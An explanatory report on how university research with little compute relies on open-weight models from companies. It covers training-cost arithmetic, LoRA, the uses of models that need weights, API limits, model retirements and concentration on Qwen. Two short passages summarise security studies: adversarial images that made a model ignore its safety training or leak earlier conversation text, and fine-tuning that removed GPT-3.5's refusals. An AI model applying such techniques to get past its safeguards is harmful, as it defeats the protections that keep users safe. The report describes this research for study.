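# The dependence of low-compute public research on open-weight AI models released by companies

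## Why researchers with little compute start from models that companies release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that other people can download it and run it on their own machines. Most of the capable ones come from companies, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's models. University groups use them heavily because training a comparable language model from scratch takes far more computing power than they have. They study a company's model or train it a little further for their own purposes. This saves a great deal of public money, but it depends on companies that can stop publishing weights whenever they like.

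### Who does low-compute public research

Low-compute public research means work by university groups, public institutes and non-profits that have between a few and a few hundred GPUs, the processors on which developers train nearly all large models. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, lists where American academics get GPUs: workstations bought with one professor's grant, clusters shared across a department or university, and supercomputers elsewhere, on which researchers apply for hours. National programmes allocate much of this supercomputer time.

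Academic researchers usually have little compute. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions and found that a typical researcher could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or weeks at the upper end. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines. Between 70% and 80% used their GPUs for tasks such as adapting existing models, running them or training small ones, and 17% trained language models of under a billion parameters from scratch. The sample was small and recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, but a much larger one points the same way. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covered papers on large general-purpose models at eight computer science conferences from 2022 to 2024, and the median accepted paper used four GPUs. That figure is probably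 low, since only about one paper in six stated a number, and 46% of the researchers whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more than they reported. About 85% of the papers whose type of funder could be identified had government money.

Access to compute varies widely around the median. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people, 6.6% of the sample, had access to 86% of all the GPUs counted. Public funding can also put researchers near the top of the range. Khandelwal and colleagues mention a Swiss initiative with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs for the country's universities, but few countries have anything comparable.

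Talent and data are also scarce, perhaps more so than compute. The more than 500 AI researchers surveyed for *Resource Democratization* worried more about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between academia and industry. One possible reason is that people choose questions they can answer with their hardware, and then notice the other limits first. Most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues asked wanted to run more expensive experiments than they could.

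### Weights, base models and degrees of openness

A language model runs as a long series of matrix multiplications. The weights (also called parameters) are the numbers in those matrices, and a "32-billion-parameter model" has 32 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect what happens inside it and change it.

Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training. The model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while the training software adjusts its weights to make it slightly better at predicting each next token. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further in a phase called post-training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller dataset, for a particular task, subject or way of behaving.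 Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that DeepSeek used distillation to make versions of its R1 reasoning model that fit on a single GPU or, for the smaller ones, a personal computer.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and everyone else sends inputs and receives outputs through an app or an API (an interface for programs). An open-weight model is released with its weights but usually without its training data or full training code. A fully open model is released with all of these and with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a fully open model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), calls the whole package the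 "model flow". With it, a researcher can trace a model's reasoning back to the documents it trained on, which is not possible with the weights alone.

Fully open models are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the training-data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The weights are enough for much research, though. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recommends open-weight models as a good starting point because a downloaded copy doesn't change and researchers can share it, whereas a company may alter or withdraw a closed model mid-study. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorted research uses of language models into eight kinds and found that seven wholly or mostly require weights.

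### What pretraining costs and what fine-tuning costs

A simple rule gives the computation that a training run needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a language model takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives this estimate by counting the operations per token. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is therefore about 6N per token.

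The rule leaves out part of the computation in attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. The omitted part grows with the length of the text but is often small. It was about 2% of the total in the pretraining run that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. The rule also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N counts only the weights that are active for a given token, although the machine must still hold all the weights in memory.

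A model the size of Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) has 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens. Suppose a research group fine-tunes all its weights on 50 million tokens, and each GPU delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum.

| | Pretraining | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6 trillion | 50 million |
| Training compute | 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
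| GPU-hours | about 800,000 | about 7 |
| Time on eight GPUs | about 11 years | about 50 minutes |

Fine-tuning takes 120,000 times less compute here. The model is the same in both columns, so 6N cancels and the whole saving comes from training on fewer tokens.

Real runs take somewhat more GPU time than the rule suggests. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained their 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, for which the rule and the same speed per GPU give about 730,000 GPU-hours. The run took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, or roughly 980,000 GPU-hours, including restarts after crashes. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the figure at about 1.05 million. For Apertus, a Swiss public model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the developers' estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴ in *Apertus* (2025). The operation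 count is therefore fairly reliable, but estimates of the speed per GPU tend to be too high. Newer chips also speed up training less than their specifications suggest. The Beam developers used Nvidia's B300, which has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second, and reached 21% of that in pretraining, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

The 120,000-fold ratio holds for one small fine-tuning run but not for all the work that follows pretraining. A research project may need a hundred such runs, with different data and settings, which would still take only about 700 GPU-hours. Building a good general reasoning model from a base model takes far more. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, partly because they ran each stage several times. If the whole cluster was busy, nine days would be about 220,000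 GPU-hours, well beyond the capacity of a group with eight GPUs. A small laboratory can therefore do narrow adaptation itself, but it relies on someone else for much of the post-training as well as the pretraining.

Small groups can pretrain small models. Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that four GPUs could reproduce it in 18 days, using well under half the original GPU time. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), eight H100s running for 15 days were just enough to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. A run of that size is enough for controlled experiments on how training works, and more groups could probably run such experiments than do. By the 6ND rule, however, it uses about 600 times less computation than the 32-billion-parameter example. Even the builders of open models often have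 to find a partner with a large machine. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which interviewed 14 such projects, found that access to compute was one of the most critical barriers and that national supercomputing centres were willing to help.

### Low-rank adaptation

For a small laboratory, memory is often a bigger obstacle to fine-tuning than time. Full fine-tuning requires keeping the weights on the GPUs, along with a gradient for each weight (the direction in which it should move) and the running averages that Adam, the usual training algorithm, maintains for each one. According to Solaiman and colleagues, loading Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory, and full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes.

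Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the guess that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. Call one of the model's weight matrices W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the researcher chooses a small rank r. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. After training, the researcher can add BA to W₀ so that the model runs as fast as the original.

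Hu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and matrices 12,288 numbers wide. A square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, A and B together hold about 98,000, roughly 1,500 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the matrices in each layer, so across the whole model they trained about 10,000 times fewer numbers than full fine-tuning would, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. It cannot fall much further, because the frozen weights must stay in memory. In the 32-billion-parameter example, the weights take 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each should be enough for LoRA, while full fine-tuning needs at least four.

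The saving in compute is much smaller. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the American AI company Thinking Machines, derives it for a square matrix of width N. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-and-add steps per token: N² each to run the model forward, carry the error signal back to the previous layer, and compute the matrix's gradient. LoRA still has to do the first two, but it replaces the third with work on the thin matrices, which takes about 6NR steps at rank R. The total is 2N² + 6NR, or slightly more than two thirds of the steps in full fine-tuning. In the worked example, that reduces 7 GPU-hours to about four and a half. Hu and colleagues measured a similar saving on GPT-3, where training with LoRA ran at 43.1 tokens a second per GPU instead of 32.5, which cuts the time by about a quarter.

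Researchers who use LoRA often give up very little quality, according to Thinking Machines. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as it was applied to all the layers and not just the attention matrices that Hu and colleagues had adapted. It also matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score on its answers, even at rank 1. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the thin matrices could store, as it does in pretraining. LoRA is therefore poorly suited to making a base model with little compute, and the small file it produces is useless without the particular model it was trained on.

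### The strategy and its four assumptions

Supporters of building on released models argue that companies have already paid for the 800,000 GPU-hours of pretraining, and that it would be wasteful for a university to pay for them again when it can adapt a released model in seven. They think public money should be spent on adapting and studying the models that companies have pretrained. *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, makes the point about applications: "There's really no need to build one from scratch".

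Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, analysed 104,226 scientific papers and found that publicly funded ones used open-weight models more than papers with no identified funding did, while papers with cloud credits from industry used them less. They do not claim that this association is causal. They also write that the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, the EU's EuroHPC and similar programmes share a contested and largely untested premise that publicly provided models and computers, with a requirement of openness, can widen participation in AI research without leaving the field dependent on private providers. Downloading a model's weights frees a laboratory from the company's servers and prices, but it does not guarantee that the company will release the weights of its next model.

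The strategy works only while four things remain true.

1. Companies keep releasing weights. Copies already on university disks would survive a halt, so research would not stop overnight, but the newest model available would get older every month.

2. The releases stay near the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months between open and closed models, from the research organisation Epoch AI. With a gap of several years, results from open models would reveal much less about the systems that people actually use.

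3. The models stay small enough to run. Solaiman and colleagues reckoned that Llama 3.1 405B needs 12 H100s at its full context length, and put the GPUs for running it at 16 bits at $300,000 or more. By Mozilla's reckoning, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the overall leader on a widely used index of capability, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. A laboratory with a single GPU is thus much further from the frontier than the four-month gap suggests. Shared services soften this a little. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) mentions the National Deep Inference Fabric in the US and its European counterpart, which let researchers examine the internal states of widely used open-weight models on other people's hardware, free of charge.

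4. The models stay legal to use. A licence can limit what a group may do with the weights or whether it may publish its own altered version, and a government can restrict a model whatever its licence allows. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

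## What researchers do with weights and what an API cannot replace

If companies stopped releasing weights, the harm to research would depend on what researchers do with them. Some studies need only a model's answers, which a company can supply through an API, but others change the model or look inside it. For the CSET study, *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) read several hundred papers to find out which uses need weights.

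### Eight uses of language models

Miller and colleagues picked eight families of open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi-3, Mistral, Falcon, and two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. For each family they took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. That gave them about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024, of which 258 used a model in a way that required the weights. They did not count papers that only sent prompts to an open-weight model, because a closed model would have worked too.

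For comparison, Miller and colleagues went through about 200 papers on closed models, of which 137 had used one. All 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 did so by prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the outputs. The other eight had fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, and Miller and colleagues found them only by searching specifically for them.

| Use | What the researcher does | Needs weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
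|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapts the model to a task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Studies the weights or the model's internal states | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Makes the model smaller or its numbers less precise | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Changes the model's workings in some other way | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Trains the model further on a large body of text | Yes | 8% |
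| Combination | Joins several models or parts of models | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measures how the model runs on particular machines | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Sends inputs and studies the outputs | No | Left out |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

In a typical fine-tuning study, researchers at Ohio State University built a chemistry dataset and trained several open-weight models on it. One of these models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Researchers can do some work of this kind through an API, but they can't use one to test a new training method, because it offers only the methods the company has built in. When researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton simplified the reward formula that steers a model towards preferred answers, they had to run the training themselves to test it.

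Continued pretraining uses the same objective as the original pretraining and usually changes all or most of the weights. Meditron, for example, is Llama 2 with continued pretraining on medical articles, abstracts and guidelines. Continued pretraining takes far more data and computing power than ordinary fine-tuning, which is probably why few papers do it.

Researchers do a good deal of security work by examining weights. In one study, they used a model's weights to work out which small changes to an image would alter the model's output. The altered images let them control what the model wrote more than 80% of the time, for example by making it ignore its safety training or reveal text from earlier in the conversation. An attacker with only an API has to find such images by trial and error.

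Compression matters especially to groups with little hardware. Nvidia researchers cut a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion and a Llama model from 8 billion to 4 billion by removing weights and then distilling. They published the compressed Mistral model, so other groups could start from it. Researchers at Cairo University combined an image model pretrained on chest X-rays with a language model to draft radiology reports. Only three papers benchmarked hardware. In one, researchers compressed a version of Llama 3 and ran it on a MacBook Pro and a Xiaomi phone.

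The most influential example of modification is FlashAttention, an algorithm that university researchers published in 2022. It reorganises the attention calculation so that a model needs less memory and runs faster on long texts. The researchers demonstrated it on GPT-2, which was then three years old and tiny by the standards of the time. The paper has more than 2,000 citations, and at least seven other papers in the sample used the algorithm. A group can evidently make a general advance with an old, small model, as long as it can examine and change the model's internals.

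Prompting is also enough for plenty of research. Researchers at Nanjing and Illinois, for example, extended a test of programming ability and compared 26 open and closed models on it. They needed only the code each model wrote.

Fine-tuning was by far the most common use of weights, and companies can partly offer it through an API. Miller and colleagues therefore compared each fine-tuning paper with what OpenAI's service allowed. They judged that most of the researchers could not have used the service, because it lacked a method or setting those researchers needed or because they had more data than it accepted. They could not judge some papers that did not give the size of their dataset.

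These percentages do not show what share of all research needs weights. Miller and colleagues chose model families mainly by downloads and leaderboard results on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and chose papers by citations. They excluded fully open families such as OLMo, so the sample includes little research on how training data shapes a model's behaviour. The sample also ends in 2024, before research became concentrated on newer Qwen models. University researchers wrote or co-wrote 87% of the papers, but company researchers contributed to half, so many of the projects may have had more computing power than a university group could get on its own. The study is good evidence that these kinds of research exist and need weights, so an API could not replace weights for all of them.

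### How much of science uses released models

A much larger study, *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), covers science as a whole. It linked 1,942 foundation models (large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks) to 268,694 papers that cite them. It then used language models to classify the sentences around each citation, to separate papers that used a model from papers that only mentioned it. Counting citations alone would have overstated use by 141% over the last five years of the data.

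In 2015, 0.03% of scientific papers used a foundation model. By 2024 the share was 1.4%, and about a third of those papers fine-tuned the model or customised it in some other way. Use reached 34% of papers in linguistics and 18% in computer science, but only 1.5% in medicine and 1% in physics. These figures miss uncited uses, such as help with drafting, and are based mostly on English-language papers.

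Since 2019, 92% of the models that scientists adopted have been open-weight. Scientists customised open-weight models in 42% of cases, compared with 23% for closed ones.

The 92% figure probably overstates how heavily science depends on companies' releases, because most of these models are small, old and unrelated to chatbots. Vision models accounted for 65% of all use and language models for 23%. The most used model in medicine, physics and engineering was ResNet-152, which classifies images, and in biology and chemistry it was AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. Even in linguistics and law it was BERT-Large, an early language model from Google. Nearly three quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had under a billion parameters, and university groups can train many models of that size themselves.

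If companies stopped releasing large language models, most scientific fields would be little affected for some time, because the models their scientists used were already three to six years old on average. The damage would come first in research on language models themselves, which makes up most of the CSET sample, and in fields that work mainly with text.

Scientists also use much smaller models than developers now build. In 2024 the median new model was 26 times larger than the median model in scientific use, up from 1.8 times five years earlier. The gap between the largest new models and those scientists typically use is even wider. Trišović and colleagues think cost and technical difficulty are plausible reasons for the gap. They also found that papers using a model ten times larger had about 1.3 times as many citations, but this is weak evidence that small models hold science back, because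 well-funded groups may have both bigger models and more readers.

Closed models were a small part of the total, but their use grew by 336% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 20% for open-weight models. Much of the growth came from language models with over 100 billion parameters. Scientists who wanted the strongest language models were already turning to APIs while open-weight models were further behind than they are now.

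### Whether closed models can support scientific claims

If more scientists turn to closed models, their conclusions will depend on systems they cannot inspect. James Michaelov of MIT and colleagues argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are generally unsuitable for studies that evaluate a model, compare models or explain how models work. They see three threats to such studies when the models are closed.

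A closed model can change while keeping its name. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's performance at identifying prime numbers varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Researchers often cannot tell which version they are using. Miller and colleagues describe a study of mathematical ability in which researchers had to use the ChatGPT website because GPT-4 had no API yet. OpenAI did not disclose the exact version behind the site or the setting that controls how random its answers are.

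A closed product also contains more than a language model. It may have hidden instructions, content filters, web search or a calculator, and users generally do not know how it picks each word from the model's candidates. If one product does better than another at arithmetic, it could have a better model or just a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. A researcher who has the weights can run the model without the rest of the product.

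The remaining threat is that an API may not provide the information researchers need. Many experiments depend on the probability that a model gives to each possible next token. In one example, a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers want to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice would be another word. They could ask a chatbot which of the two is more plausible, but that tests its ability to answer questions, which tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Doctors who wanted to know how confident a model was in a diagnosis would have the same difficulty, since the percentage a chatbot writes may not match the probability the model calculated.

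The argument is convincing for claims about language models in general, but weaker for studies of the products people use. Someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice has to test ChatGPT, including its hidden filters and instructions. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for such studies. They also accept them for existence proofs, where one observed case shows that a system can do something, and for producing answers that people can check independently, such as mathematical proofs. ChatGPT still changes between versions, so a finding about it is shown only for the dates when it was tested. That may be enough for an audit or a warning to the public.

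Some of the best work on closed models includes the same experiment on an open one. In a study described by Miller and colleagues, researchers used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, and it became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on about 50,000 harmless examples also weakened its safety training. The researchers needed a commercial model with serious safety training to show that the problem affected real products, but they also tested Llama 2, which other people can still download and examine. Testing both kinds of model seems a better rule than avoiding closed models altogether. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to be able to reject papers that do not justify their use of a closed model, which is reasonable as long as reviewers accept "people use this product" as a justification.

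Even with open weights, researchers cannot check whether the model saw the test questions during training if the developer keeps the training data secret. Results can also vary with the software and hardware, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report both and to keep their own copy of the weights.

### What an API allows

Their argument mainly concerns products like the ChatGPT website. An API usually gives researchers more control, often letting them choose a dated version of a model and adjust some text-generation settings. Some APIs also report the probabilities of the words the model produced. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both long retired, that gives probabilities for words the researcher has chosen. Without those probabilities, the experiment with the leaves and the water is impossible. They also know of no closed model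 that gives access to its internal states.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service was the most useful test of how far an API could go, since Miller and colleagues considered it more customisable than its rivals. In June 2025 it worked as follows:

- A customer could fine-tune eight models, most of them variants of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.
- There were three training methods: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The last worked with only one model.
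- The customer could set the number of passes through the data, the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update) and a multiplier for the size of each update.
- During training, the customer could see the model's error on the training data and on separate test data, and how often it predicted the right token.
- Each training file could hold up to 512 megabytes, and customers could ask for more.

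The size limit was fairly loose. At about four characters per token, 512 megabytes of English text is roughly 130 million tokens, more than twice as much as in the worked example of fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model. The lack of control was a greater obstacle, and nobody outside OpenAI could see which weights had changed. Researchers who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the American bar exam reported that they could not properly interpret the settings they were changing. Another group trained the same model to plan the movements of a self-driving car, but could not measure its response time, so they could not tell whether it was fast enough for real traffic.

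OpenAI also changed the service during the CSET project, halving the one-gigabyte size limit and adding two of the three training methods. One of the added methods, learning from pairs of answers, was common in the open-weight papers, so some work that required weights at the time would have been partly possible through the API a year later.

OpenAI is now closing the service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and in July it cut off organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. They can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base model, which will happen on 14 January for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both. A group that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to use the result. According to a user in the forum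 thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, the only other model still open to fine-tuning was o4-mini, which OpenAI had already scheduled for retirement in October 2026. If that is right, there will be no self-service fine-tuning of OpenAI's models after mid-January.

Other companies may continue to offer fine-tuning, although Miller and colleagues found no paper in their sample that used such a service. In principle, companies could also offer much more than OpenAI did, including fixed model versions and full token probabilities. But wider access helps competitors learn how a model works, and a company earns little from the few customers who want to study a model's internals. Individual researchers may still negotiate special access, but they cannot plan a field's work around it.

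### Retired models and lost results

The best-known case of a company withdrawing a model from researchers is Codex, OpenAI's family of models for writing computer code. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company announced the shutdown on 20 March 2023 and set it for 23 March, giving people who were using Codex in experiments three days to finish. The strongest version, code-davinci-002, is listed again with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024, which suggests that some access continued after March.

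OpenAI retired the original GPT-3 models on that same day in January 2024. It also shut down the models that customers had fine-tuned through its first fine-tuning service and told those customers to fine-tune newer base models instead. A research group could keep its data and repeat the training, but it could not get back the model it had described in its paper.

The same is now happening to GPT-4. OpenAI has scheduled the last versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and the remaining versions of GPT-4o for January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to use OpenAI's standard API to repeat any of the 64 GPT-4 studies in the CSET sample on the original model. Their findings may still be true, and researchers can try the same prompts on newer models. But if the results differ, they won't be able to tell whether the first study was wrong or the newer model behaves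 differently.

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019, and 49 of the CSET papers used the model in ways that required the weights. Researchers can still repeat that work. GPT-3 was newer and far more capable, but OpenAI removed it from its API after less than four years.

Companies now give more warning than they did with Codex. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. Preview models can disappear after about two weeks. But OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although both appear to be generally available. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a retired model, but this is unlikely to help a group that chose an API because it had little money for hardware. Six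 months is short for academic work, since peer review alone can take that long.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement. The company says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and hopes to make them publicly available again. Preserving the weights is better for science than deleting them because Anthropic could later restore access, but it has set no date and the decision remains with the company.

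## How much research rests on a few model families, and what that does to results

Researchers who adapt open-weight models now rely heavily on one family, Alibaba's Qwen. If most laboratories use the same company's models, researchers can mistake those models' quirks for facts about language models in general. A series of experiments in 2025 showed how badly relying on Qwen can mislead them.

### Downloads, derivatives and papers

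The most quoted figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Qwen models had 942.1 million downloads, about twice the 476.0 million for Meta's Llama models. In February, 69% of newly uploaded derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions of existing models, including LoRA files) were based on a Qwen model.

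A download is any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a university that fetches a model once and copies it to fifty machines adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads, and many of the popular small ones are Qwen models. Totals also vary by source. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its open-weight models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million for Qwen in February, and six months at that rate would total less than a billion.

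Derivatives are closer to research, because somebody has at least changed the model. Lambert and Brand identify the parent from a tag on the model's page and leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies converted to run on personal computers. But companies and hobbyists upload derivatives too, and a research group may never upload the models it trains for a paper. Some uploads are spam, which Lambert and Brand consider the main cause of a jump in Qwen's share in June 2024.

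Published papers are a better guide. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model as a research tool or an object of study. A classifier separated use from mere mention with about 89% accuracy. Dunivin then separated the papers that used one model family from those that used several. The table shows the share of each group that used each family in the first half of 2026.

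| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini (closed) | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude (closed) | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers and about 30% of the open-weight uses in papers that used several families. Research is thus less concentrated than the 69% share of derivatives suggests, and most papers that use Qwen also use another family. The 3,544 papers from those six months that used only Qwen are the most at risk.

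Reliance on Qwen also varies by country. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. These estimates are uncertain because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 Qwen papers.

Counting models by name can also make research look more varied than it is. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the most downloaded models of its size, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. A researcher who tests a method on this model and on an ordinary Qwen has used models from two companies that share a single pretraining run.

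### From Llama to Qwen

Qwen is the third default model family in about three years. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were built on models from the French company Mistral. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and Llama's share peaked at 44% in August. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in many sizes that September, and people who fine-tune models began switching to it. Qwen's share of new derivatives was 1% in January 2024 and stayed at 40% or more from May 2025. In September 2025, Qwen passed Llama in total downloads.

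Llama's share of single-family papers rose until 2025, when it reached 12.0%, a year after Llama peaked among derivatives. Old models also stay in use. In May 2026, the most downloaded model with seven to nine billion parameters was Llama 3.1 8B, which was almost two years old. Researchers could therefore keep working with a family for some time after its developer stopped improving it, although their results would apply less and less to current models.

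Even so, models go out of use faster than they used to. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) calls specialising in one model "a depreciating investment". The study tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of those released in 2022 after two. Lifespan, defined as the time that use stays above half its peak, was 23% shorter with each later release year. Release year predicted lifespan better than a model's size or whether its weights were open. Recent models were counted only if their use had already peaked, which favours short lifespans, but the trend held when Trišović required a minimum age.

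Trišović does not estimate how much compute it takes to move to another model, but the earlier example of a 32-billion-parameter model gives a rough figure. A hundred fine-tuning runs took about 700 GPU-hours, or just under four days on eight GPUs. A group comparing its method with three older ones must also rerun those three on the new model, because their scores on the old model are no longer a fair comparison. That brings the total to about two weeks on the same GPUs, which is manageable for most groups.

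The researchers' time probably costs more. A recipe that works on one family can fail on another. In one experiment described below, starting every answer with a sentence about using Python raised one Qwen model's maths score by 15 points and lowered a Llama model's by almost 22. Researchers have to find new prompts, learning rates and answer formats, and a reasonable guess is that this takes a doctoral student a month or two.

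Interpretability groups, which study what happens inside a model, lose more when they change models. Many of them use sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal states into more readable parts. A sparse autoencoder works only for the model it was trained on, so a group that switches has to train new ones and work out again what each part means. This extra work gives laboratories a good reason to stay with the default model. A shared default also makes papers easier to compare, as long as the model is typical.

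### Rewards that should have taught nothing

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, became the usual choice for research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a program checks the model's final answer to a problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Several groups reported large gains even when they replaced the correct answers with much weaker signals.

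In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how weak the reward signal could get. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B five times with the same settings but a different rule for giving rewards each time. All five runs used problems from one dataset, but the run that rewarded incorrect answers used only the problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong. They tested each trained model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which the original model had solved 49.4%.

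| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers that matched the most common of the untrained model's 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers that matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the instructions asked for | 13.8 |

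Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the weak rewards. Llama and OLMo 2, Ai2's fully open model, mostly changed little or got worse unless the rewards were informative.

They also tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often did nothing for the other families. A group that had tested either method only on Qwen could reasonably have concluded that it improved reasoning in models generally.

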